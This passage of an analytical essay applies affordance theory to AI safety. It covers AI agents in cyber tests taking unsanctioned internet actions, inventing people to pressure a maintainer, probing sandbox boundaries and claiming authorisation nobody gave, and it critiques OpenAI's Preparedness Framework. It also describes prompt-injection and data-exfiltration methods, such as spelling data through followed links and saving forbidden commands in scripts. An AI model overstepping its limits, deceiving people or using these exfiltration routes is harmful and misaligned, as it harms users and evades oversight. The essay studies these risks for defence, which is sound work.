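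No list of connections and permissions would have included this route. An analyst could have allowed for it only by assuming that the agent could find unknown flaws, and whether that was realistic depended on the model's hacking ability, which OpenAI was measuring when the models got out. Whether a model would use the flaw is a separate question. In a simplified simulation of the case, none of Anthropic's released models attacked Hugging Face, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks where it could cheat did.

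The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had given its agents internet access so they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

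An analysis of affordances seems better suited to this case than to any of the others. Everyone knew about the connection, and Stix and colleagues had already advised asking whether a task needs an affordance and what else that affordance would allow. The task needed downloads but did not need agents to open accounts or write to strangers. AISI says it had not expected agents to use the connection against real people, and that it was too slow to reconsider an old judgement about the risk as models improved. It is now building finer network controls, and its staff must justify internet access each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

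Two details would have been harder to foresee. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within its scope. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and accounts that later agents found and reused. An analyst who considered each run separately would have missed that one agent could create opportunities for later ones.

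AISI also could not have learned from the analysis which model to worry about. Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. The comparison is imperfect because the runs covered two simulated networks and some had the faulty prompt, but a difference this large probably reflects the models as well as the setting.

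Models also differed in this way outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave them simulated coding jobs, such as data engineering, that they could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of the test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. An inventory could have recorded the boundary, but not which models would try to cross it. Isolating the tests from the internet protects outside websites whichever model is being tested, if the isolation holds. Anthropic now also does this by default in its own cyber evaluations. However, isolation makes the tests less realistic, and AISI had allowed internet access to make them realistic.

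## Grading how strongly a technology invites or blocks an action

In Anthropic's replays of Claude Opus 4.7's intrusion, a notice on the company's website made the model much less likely to act there, and a prohibition from the operator stopped it completely. The model could reach the site with or without them, so an inventory that records only whether an action is possible would not distinguish these cases.

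*Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) proposes grading how strongly a technology pushes people towards an action or away from it. The proposal responds to the complaint that affordance theory relies on a "false binary", in which an object either affords an action or does not. Jenny Davis, a sociologist, later expanded this "mechanisms and conditions" framework into a book, *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), where she argues that the useful questions are how objects afford, for whom and under what circumstances.

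### Six mechanisms

The mechanisms are request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. Requests and demands start with the technology, while encouraging, discouraging and refusing are responses to something the user may want to do. A technology allows an action when it leaves the action possible but does little to promote or hinder it. These verbs describe the effects of choices that designers made, knowingly or not, and don't imply that the technology has wishes.

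In 2015, Davis used the example of an online form to explain the difference between requests and demands on The Society Pages, a sociology site. The form requests that an applicant fill in every box, but it demands only the boxes with a red star.

| Mechanism | What the design does | Example from an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for an action but works without it | A chatbot asks the user to rate its answer |
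| Demand | Does not work without the action | An image generator produces nothing until the user creates an account |
| Encourage | Makes an action easier or more attractive | A coding assistant has one large button that accepts all its edits |
| Discourage | Makes an action harder but leaves it possible | ChatGPT once made it difficult for users to keep their chats out of training data |
| Refuse | Makes an action impossible | A writing assistant with no email connection cannot send the letter it has drafted |
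| Allow | Leaves an action possible, with relative indifference | A translation tool handles a love letter and a scam message alike |

*Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) describes the research behind the ChatGPT example. Users who did not want OpenAI to train future models on their chats had to give up their chat history or find a request hidden in an FAQ page. None of the study's participants managed the second option.

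In Davis's framework, a technology refuses an action only if nobody can work around the block, which is stricter than the everyday use of "refuse" for chatbots. A chatbot that declines to write malicious code, but produces it when the user rephrases the request, has only discouraged the user. Similarly, an instruction to stay off the internet only discourages an AI agent from going online, whereas a machine with no network connection refuses that action.

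The framework is not numerical, but an evaluator could make it so. Let $p_0$ be the share of people or agents who take an action under a neutral design, and $p_1$ the share who take it with an added feature. The feature encourages the action if $p_1 > p_0$, discourages it if $0 < p_1 < p_0$, and refuses it if $p_1 = 0$. By this measure, the website notice discouraged Opus 4.7, since it cut the rate by two-thirds. The operator's prohibition appears to be a refusal, but testing alone cannot establish that. If a model never takes the action in 100 independent replays, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would still produce this result about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). To show that the action is impossible, the evaluator has to examine the setting.

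### Three conditions

The same feature can affect two people differently. In *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, an interview with Laddapong, Davis attributes this to three conditions. Perception is what someone knows about a technology's functions. Dexterity is their skill and capacity to operate it. Cultural and institutional legitimacy is how much social support they have for using it.

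Suppose a coding agent has a setting that lets it run commands without asking for approval. An experienced engineer knows about the setting, can switch it on from the command line and works in a team where everyone does so. A new colleague may not know it exists, or may know but fear a reprimand. The participants in the ChatGPT study could not find the request form, so a design that discouraged others amounted to a refusal for them.

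The conditions roughly match the three factors in the earlier formula for deliberate actions. Perception affects whether someone believes an action is possible, legitimacy affects whether they try it, and dexterity affects whether they succeed. The match is closest for ordinary users. A fraudster may not care whether an employer would approve, and an AI agent may be wrong about what it is authorised to do, as Opus 4.7 was when it claimed authorisation that nobody had given it.

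### Machine-learning systems

In *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (2023), Davis applies the framework to the gap between principles and practice, in which careful codes and commitments weaken during product development. Davis uses cases from work, policing and housing justice to ask what effects technical choices have, and on whom. In an earlier talk, *‘Affordances’ for Machine Learning* (2022), Davis analysed one system and then imagined how to remake it.

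For example, a hypothetical hiring tool might rank job applicants and give a low rank to anyone with a gap in their employment. It demands that applicants upload a CV and refuses them access to their scores. It lists the highest-ranked applicants first, which encourages the recruiter to interview them and discourages the recruiter from looking at number 300. The recruiter can still interview anyone, so an analyst who considered only which actions are possible would conclude that the tool excludes nobody.

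Suppose a model that ranks job applicants penalises gaps in employment, and a good applicant ranks low after spending three years caring for a parent. The applicant might still be considered by a senior recruiter who knows about the penalty, can re-sort the list and has the authority to depart from it. A temporary worker in the same office probably would not step in. An audit of the model could find the penalty, but it would not show which recruiters could correct for it.

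In the second step, the designers might show all qualified applicants in random order, which removes the encouragement. Or they might make the recruiter give a reason before rejecting anyone with a gap, which adds a demand. Neither change alters the model. An experiment would be needed to find out whether either makes hiring fairer, because it is easier to predict the direction of an effect with the framework than its size.

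### Coding OpenAI's safety policy

The most direct application to AI safety treats a policy document as the technology. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, including Davis, coded OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company handles its models' most dangerous capabilities. The framework concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two capability thresholds, High for models that significantly increase existing risks of such harm and Critical for models that create a new kind of risk.

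Coggins and colleagues first compared OpenAI's priorities with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. OpenAI prioritizes evaluating three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The researchers matched these to three of the categories and coded the document as requesting some evaluation in each. OpenAI does not prioritize evaluating the other 21. The researchers found that the document requests only research in three of those and merely allows evaluation in the remaining 18. Even the category that includes weapons is only partly covered, since the document does not request evaluations for lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

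The figure of 21 is a poor measure of how much danger OpenAI neglects. It gives equal weight to a category containing cyberattacks and weapons of mass harm and one on unequal performance across groups. Several categories, such as exposure to toxic content, have little to do with harm on the scale that the policy addresses. OpenAI also tests for many problems outside this policy, and Coggins and colleagues list hallucinations, bias and scheming among those it examined in its o3 and o4-mini models.

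Their objection to OpenAI's selection criteria is stronger. OpenAI prioritises only risks that are measurable and new, and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. But a capability could cause severe harm slowly, or in a way nobody yet knows how to measure.

The researchers then coded what the document makes possible for three actors: OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates; the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends safeguards; and the board's Safety and Security Committee. The table gives some of the researchers' codes, with alternatives another coder might have chosen.

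| Provision | Actor | Code chosen by Coggins and colleagues | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO can decide without the advisory group | CEO | Allows the CEO to bypass risk evaluations | None obvious |
| The same provision | Advisory group | Refuses the group any power to block such a decision | Discourages blocking, if a document cannot compel anyone |
| The board may reverse a decision | Board committee | Requests safety interventions when necessary | Allows them |
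| OpenAI drops the levels "low" and "medium" | CEO | Encourages deployment at Medium capability | Allows it |

Coding by actor is clearly better here, because the first provision gives the CEO freedom by taking power from the advisory group. A summary of what "OpenAI" may do would not show this.

The code for Medium capability is the least convincing. OpenAI said it dropped the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. The change also did little to widen what OpenAI could release at Medium, since it had previously ruled out only models that posed more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025). Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already deployed its o1 model after finding Medium capability for biological and chemical harm and for persuasion. That shows OpenAI's rules allowed such a release, but to show that they encouraged it, the researchers would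 need some feature that made release more attractive. The best candidate is a passage that lets the advisory group recommend "no further action" for a model below the High threshold, which spares the company the cost of extra safeguards.

Coggins and colleagues call their method replicable but report no measure of agreement between coders. Agreement was one of the tests set out at the start, and a plain percentage would not be enough to pass it, because one code is so common. If two coders each assigned 18 of the 24 categories to "allows", three to "some evaluation" and three to "some research", they would agree on about 59% of them by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

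$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on 20 of the 24 categories, or 83%, would give a kappa of only 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

### Whether any policy could "demand" something

Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the document demands no evaluation of any risk, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". In their version of the framework, nobody can work around a demand. But people can disregard any text, so on this strict reading no written policy could demand anything, whatever it said. A promise by OpenAI never to release a model without written approval from outside inspectors would not have counted as a demand. Neither would the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which the researchers propose as a future subject for the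 method.

They also apply the rule inconsistently. Under the rule, a refusal must be as hard to work around as a demand, yet they code the document as refusing the advisory group a veto. If the document cannot make a CEO commission an evaluation, it cannot stop an advisory group from blocking a release either.

Their tables of mechanisms also omit the document's strongest wording. OpenAI writes that systems with High capability "must have safeguards" that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment. For Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

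Coggins and colleagues' main conclusion, that the document guarantees nothing, does not depend on their argument about PDFs. The CEO appoints the members of the advisory group, is responsible for funding the work and can reject the group's recommendations. The board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them, but it does not have to. Coggins and colleagues add that the CEO co-leads the committee, citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement, but Sam Altman, the CEO, left the committee that September. Even without that point, a policy that gave outside inspectors a veto would receive different codes, so this part of the analysis does depend on what OpenAI wrote.

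A better definition would count a rule as a demand when someone other than the party it binds can enforce it. Coders would then ask who can waive the rule and what happens to a party that breaks it. The answers can change even if the document doesn't, for instance when a government passes a law requiring companies to follow their own policies.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically study the document's regulatory context. They also analysed only one policy and considered only three actors inside OpenAI, leaving out AI models, other developers and other bodies involved in governing AI. The regulatory gap became more important in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. The new framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation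 and loss of control, neither of which was among the three areas OpenAI prioritised in 2025. According to OpenAI (2026), the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a short review on an online forum, reaches a similar verdict without using affordance theory. It concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI could therefore obey every "must" and still do little, depending on how it interprets "sufficiently minimise". Codes for the strength of a provision don't capture this weakness, because a provision can be strictly binding but vague about what it requires.

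### The policy after a model reached Critical

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply the clause about halting development. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many research tasks involving Astra remained paused until they met stricter security rules.

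Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the policy had committed OpenAI to a pause at this threshold, and that the company had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. So the written policy may have had some force. But OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Astra results and the breach of Hugging Face by another of its models, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

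The pause was also partial. Some Astra training and evaluations already met the stricter rules, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while the largest run waited. This may still comply with the policy, which calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. In Davis's terms, the policy's call for a halt looks more like a request that the company took seriously than a demand. Coggins and colleagues had made no dated prediction about such a case, so the episode does not test how well their method anticipates events.

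OpenAI has since promised to revise the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. But when it designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still linked to the April 2025 update. The codes therefore describe the policy in force at the time of the designation.

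A policy's effect also depends on who carries it out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the *Financial Times* reported the disbanding of OpenAI's preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. If the people who understand the evaluations leave, the same policy may have less effect, because a company needs dexterity, one of the framework's conditions, to follow its own rules.

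### Interfaces and aspirations

Ibrahim and colleagues also used the framework to review articles on harmful interface designs in AI systems. Their search in early 2024 returned 295 records, of which 17 met their criteria, and they added ten from other sources. They recorded what each design looked like, which of the six mechanisms it used and what effect it had. The review covers deceptive design, human-like features, misleading explanations and interfaces so smooth that people act on impulse.

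In one experiment in the review, Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that an AI system's motives were good, evil or neutral. This changed how people understood the system and interacted with it, although the model was the same throughout. An audit of the model alone could not have detected the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues add that an adaptive system learns from the behaviour it prompts in people, so a small push from the interface can grow over time.

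In the review, a design counts as harmful if it has a negative impact, whatever its designers intended. An analyst therefore doesn't have to guess at motives, but can be sure of the label only after the harm has occurred. To use the review for prediction, a safety team would have to treat each pattern as a hypothesis and test it on the new product. The products have also changed a great deal since 2024.

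*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) extends the concept of affordance from what people can do to what they can imagine becoming. An "aspirational affordance" is a way in which shared ideas, images and stories shape what people consider achievable or worth pursuing. Aspirational harm occurs when AI distorts or narrows these resources so much that people can no longer imagine possibilities relevant to them. Fazelpour and Magnani are more worried about AI than about films or advertising because it influences people in private, personalised conversations that the public cannot easily criticise, and because a few companies control the systems.

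Fazelpour and Magnani object to tests that look only at a model's outputs. A typical test for stereotyping measures how often a system associates a group with some attribute. But research has found that disparities in these associations do not reliably predict how the outputs affect people's beliefs, which also depends on who those people are and what they already think. Evaluators who ask Davis's question, "for whom and under what circumstances", have to study the audience as well, but the question does not give them a way to estimate the size of the effect.

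Suppose a careers chatbot told girls that engineering is gruelling and told boys that it is exciting. An auditor could find the difference within an hour by comparing its answers. To find out whether the chatbot led any girls to give up on engineering, researchers would have to follow students for years and compare those who used it with similar students who did not.

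## Listing what an AI agent's tools make possible

Analysts have to identify an action before they can grade how strongly a setting invites it. For an AI agent, they can start by listing its tools, permissions and connected systems, then work out which actions each one allows. These two steps are mostly clerical. They can then combine the actions into sequences and mark the ones that could do harm. Combining actions produces far more sequences than anyone can read, so the method depends on good ways of reducing the number.

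### What goes into the inventory

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an agent as four parts:

$$A = (M, T, E, P)$$

$M$ is the language model, $T$ is its set of tools, $E$ is the environment they run in, and $P$ is the authority and privileges available to the agent. According to Goel, security risks arise when $P$ exceeds what the task needs and the agent's tools can use the excess.

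An analyst who lists only an agent's tools can miss much of what the agent can do. Suppose an agent's program for opening attachments runs on a server that also holds the password to a company's cloud storage. Any command on that server can use the password, although nobody decided to give the agent that access. Goel calls this "ambient authority". An agent can also gain privileges indirectly. For example, a coding agent in a locked-down container may be able to start the company's automated release process, which has much wider access than the agent.

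Goel tested GPT-5.1 with five tools in four scenarios, running each ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one. Without safeguards, the agent overstepped its task in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario. In three scenarios, a simple safeguard, such as removing passwords from the environment, cut the rate to zero. In the fourth, a filter for malicious instructions reduced it only from 90% to 50%. Ten runs is a small sample, and an agent that oversteps 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of ten clean runs. Goel also tested only one model, so the experiment shows that the setting matters but can't show how much the choice of model matters.

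Permissions need a separate column. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

### An email assistant with 12 tools

The table below is an inventory for an invented email assistant. The last three columns record properties that matter for data theft.

| Tool | Brings in text from outsiders | Reaches private data | Can send data out |
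|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read a message | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open an attachment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the calendar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch a web page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Look up a contact | No | Yes | No |
| Read the user's files | No | Yes | No |
| Create a forwarding rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share a file by link | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send a message | No | No | Yes |
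| Send a calendar invitation | No | No | Yes |
| Delete a message | No | No | No |

Some of these entries are not obvious. For example, the calendar contains text from outsiders because anyone can send the user an invitation. Fetching a web page can send data out because the agent can put the data in the address it requests.

There are $\binom{12}{3} = 220$ ways to choose three of the 12 tools. But an agent can use tools in any order and use the same one twice, so the number of chains of one to four uses is

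$$12 + 12^2 + 12^3 + 12^4 = 22{,}620$$

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied 12,230 tools published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Their reviewers needed an average of 21 seconds to check an AI model's judgement of what one tool could do. At that pace, a reviewer would finish the 12 email tools in about four minutes and the chains of up to four uses in 132 hours. Allowing a fifth use would add 248,832 chains. These figures leave out the details of each use, since "send a message" is a single entry whether the message goes to the user's manager or to a thief.

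### Rules that name dangerous combinations

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a short rule for finding dangerous combinations of capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an attacker can write an email that tells the assistant to forward the user's password resets, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent lacks any one of the three properties, the attacker cannot use it to steal private data.

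No single tool in the table has all three properties, but 24 of the 66 pairs do, such as a tool that reads messages and one that sends them. Of the 220 sets of three tools, 148 have all three properties, and each contains at least one of those 24 pairs. A reviewer can therefore examine 24 pairs instead of thousands of chains. All 24 include one of the five tools that can send data out, so the company could address every pair by restricting those five tools. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2026 with ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests.

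Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Changing state includes deleting things, so four more pairs in the table become dangerous, such as reading a message and deleting one. Meta's example is also an email assistant, whose developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

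Willison welcomed the extension in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but later added an objection. Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe", but Willison pointed out that an agent with both can do harm without access to private data. For instance, a web page could trick the agent into filling a public forum with spam. Meta says that satisfying the rule does not sufficiently protect against other dangers, including the agent's own mistakes.

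Neither rule refers to the model. An analyst can use either one to predict that an agent with all three properties is open to attack, and that an agent lacking any one of them is safe from that attack whichever model it uses. The second prediction is more reliable because the attack has no route, while the first assumes that the model will fall for the attack.

### How well the rules have predicted leaks

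Zhao and colleagues looked for almost the same three properties in 12,230 tools. An AI model flagged 5,666 of them as potentially risky, and further checks confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the properties. Of these, 487 could bring in outside content, 406 could reach private data, 190 could send data out, and only two could do all three. Choosing one tool for each role gives about 38 million combinations, which is far fewer than the roughly 305 billion possible sets of three tools from the whole collection but still far too many to review by hand.

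The researchers then built ten chains from popular tools, nine of them by randomly pairing tools from different suppliers, and attacked each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once. Overall, 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded, with between zero and eight successes per chain. Most chains that fit the rule could therefore leak, but the rule did not predict how often. The attack worked on only five of the seven models tested. All ten chains had all three properties, so the experiment could not show what happens when one is missing.

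Commercial products have also continued to leak data in the way Willison described. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records demonstrations against Notion and Salesforce in September 2025, Google's Antigravity that November, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in 2026. This is some evidence of foresight, because the warning was published before these cases. But Willison had generalised from more than a dozen earlier leaks and did not predict which products would leak next. Most of the later cases were demonstrations by researchers rather than known thefts, and a collection of leaks leaves out products that had all three properties and never leaked.

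Several of these cases depended on a hidden affordance. Claude Cowork could send data only to approved addresses, but one of those was Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account. Claude's chat assistant could open web addresses only if they came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the assistant to spell out the user's name by following the links. An analyst reading the access rules would probably have concluded in both cases that the agent could not send data out.

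Newer models may make the first prediction too pessimistic. In a test that Anthropic commissioned and Willison reported in August 2026, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The models were running in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, which decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.4%, or about four successes per 1,000 messages. Willison wants more independent confirmation. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, showed that adaptive attacks could defeat 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks.

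The same article by Anthropic weakens the case for human approval, Meta's fallback. The company asked 1,053 paid testers to approve or refuse an agent's actions, and slipped in one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies agents that combine harmless facts into a sensitive conclusion while carrying out an innocent request. For example, an assistant might infer an illness from a pharmacy receipt and a gap in the calendar, then mention it in a reply to a colleague. Untrusted text can also come from the model itself. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes a report from OpenAI that some models in training, when writing summaries because they were running short of space, included instructions that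 subverted the models themselves. An analyst who treated only outside text as untrusted would miss this.

### Searching for chains automatically

Another way to reduce the work is to have software read the tools' source code. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Smith in Action* for 90,200 tools from 10,121 MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. For each ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model judged whether the first could feed or enable the second. Fixed rules then kept only chains of up to four tools that began with input an outsider could control and ended with an effect on the server or network. The search produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 8,422 of which involved more than one tool.

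The researchers took a random sample of 100 servers and tried each reported attack chain on an isolated machine. Of the 20 chains, 19 worked. When they ran only the last tool in each of the 19, the harmful effect never occurred, so an analyst who reviewed the tools one at a time could easily have missed these harms. Three existing scanners found no chains on the same servers, and a language model on its own found six. This is good evidence for coverage, one of the four tests set out at the start, because different methods examined the same systems.

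The filters for weak evidence removed many false alarms but also about a quarter of the real flaws. With the filters switched off, reports rose from 150 to 519 and confirmed flaws from 124 to 168. The search also covered one server at a time, whereas nine of the ten chains that Zhao and colleagues built crossed from one server to another. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) suggests controlling chains as the agent runs, because individually authorised calls can together give more access than any single policy was meant to grant.

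### Risk registers and older hazard analysis

Organisations that cannot build such software can start from a ready-made list. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which includes a draft risk register. Each entry combines a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm. For example, an agent that can manage files (the source) may make a mistake (the failure) and overwrite a database (the harm). The 20 sources, three types of failure and nine types of harm give 540 possible combinations, not all of which make sense.

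An organisation scores each relevant risk from one to five for impact and likelihood, and deals with those above a threshold. In the framework's examples, this shortens the list of risks from 38 to 10 for a research assistant, and from 48 to 25 for an agent that builds web apps. The second final list is longer partly because the imaginary company in that example is more cautious, so the length of the final list depends on the organisation as well as the agent.

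A shared register should help analysts agree, but it has two weaknesses for prediction. The paper suggests keeping only risks that research or real cases support, which excludes harms that nobody has yet seen. The paper also leaves risks from combined capabilities among the "residual" ones to consider after the safeguards are in place, although the email assistant's leaks come from such combinations.

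Engineers can list possible failures with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team states what each part of a plant should do, then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" to find ways it could deviate. If an AI assistant should email the person the user named, "no" could mean the message is never sent, "more" could mean it goes to the whole address book, and "other than" could mean it goes to a stranger.

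System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts by listing the losses to prevent and mapping who or what controls each process. The analyst then asks whether each control action could be dangerous if the controller fails to take it, takes it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. That makes four questions per tool, or 48 for the 12 email tools. The analyst then looks for causes of the dangers found, including a controller's false beliefs about the process.

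STPA already accounts for the difference between what is possible and what an agent believes is possible. The idea of affordance adds a prompt to look for uses that no designer intended, such as putting stolen data in a web address. A team looking for deviations might overlook such a use because the tool is working correctly, though the HAZOP guide word "as well as" could bring it up. The idea also gives analysts a reason to redo the list when the company changes the model, because affordances are relative to an agent.

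Hazard analysis gives affordance analysts a fixed set of questions and a reason to consider missing actions. In Anthropic's January incident, a command for ending the task did not work, and the guide word "no" would have prompted someone to ask about that possibility. It makes sense to combine the methods, using affordances to find the actions and STPA's questions to examine them.

### What published tools let agents do

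We can learn little about agents in general from a list of one agent's tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools to see what agents can do and how that is changing. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry, then used an AI model to discard entries that were not real servers, which left 19,388. The model sorted the servers' tools into perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). When 14 people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools, they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

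Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein had download figures for about a fifth of the servers. These figures count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so they are a poor guide to what agents did but a better one to the tools they had available, which is what matters for analysing affordances.

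To judge the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US survey in which workers rated how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as managing computer systems. Finance was the main exception, with many more action tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In other high-stakes fields, tools usually did the less serious parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

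The rating describes an occupation, though, so it can be wrong for a particular tool. A program that formats a trader's spreadsheets could be rated high-stakes, and a web browser could be rated as ordinary office software even though an agent can use it to reach a bank's website. The data also omit private tools, and Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

### The command line as the hardest case

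Tools such as browsers and command lines grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period. Stein calls them general-purpose because they give an agent access to an open-ended environment. They are hard to identify, as Stein's reviewers agreed only modestly about which tools were general-purpose (a kappa of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action).

A command line takes up one row in an inventory, but it lets an agent do almost anything the computer can do. Zhao and colleagues found two tools with all three dangerous properties, and one of them ran commands. Restrictions on an agent's other tools may have little effect if it also has a command line. In the attack on Antigravity, the file-reading tools would not open a file of passwords, so Google's model used the command line to print the contents. Zha and colleagues describe a server that rejected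 dangerous commands, such as the one for deleting files. The attacker used a second tool to save the forbidden command in a script, then asked the server to run the script.

Under Willison's rule, an agent with a command line, an internet connection and any private file has all three properties. That describes many coding agents, so the rule doesn't help a safety team decide which of them to examine first. In Goel's experiment, the agent used the command line in 40% of runs that needed only file tools. Removing the command line stopped this, but the share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 60%.

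Listing what an agent can reach through the command line is more practical than listing what it can do there. Nobody can list every possible command, but a company can list the files, passwords and network connections on a machine. In Goel's terms, the analyst turns from the tools $T$ to the environment $E$ and the privileges $P$. An agent on a machine with a copy of one project, no passwords and no network can ruin that copy but do little other damage. If a coding agent needs passwords, Willison recommends giving it passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits. The model's skill still affects how much an agent can do with a command line, more than it does with a narrow tool.

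Stein points out that current agent software can allow or block narrow tools by name but has to ask the user about risky uses of general-purpose tools, which tires the user as those uses multiply. Stein suggests requiring human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers. A bank that requires the customer's fingerprint can stop a transfer whether the agent used a payment tool, a browser or a script.

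## Working out what an AI system offers to people who intend harm

When an AI agent causes harm by itself, an analyst asks what its tools allow it to do. In cases of misuse, the agent in Gibson's sense is a person, and the AI system is part of that person's environment. What the system affords then depends on the person's skill and resources as well as on the model. The analyst must also consider the person's aims, and inspecting the system won't show what they are. For example, a bank employee and a fraudster need the same ability to write a convincing letter from the bank.

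People can do harm with features they are entitled to use. For example, an abusive partner who sets up the home's smart speaker and keeps the administrator password can review the other partner's voice requests without breaking into anything. Cutting permissions to the minimum does not help here, because the abuser grants them.

### How much help a system gives, and to whom

According to the uncalibrated formula for assisted capability introduced earlier, what a person can achieve with an AI system depends on their own capability, the AI's capability and the outside access available to both. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that the AI's effect varies with the person's expertise, the task, the model's reliability, the available tools and information, and any restrictions on use.

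Anyone who claims that an AI system has amplified a person's abilities has to specify the baseline. A chatbot may add a great deal to what someone could do from memory but little to what they could do in an afternoon with a search engine.

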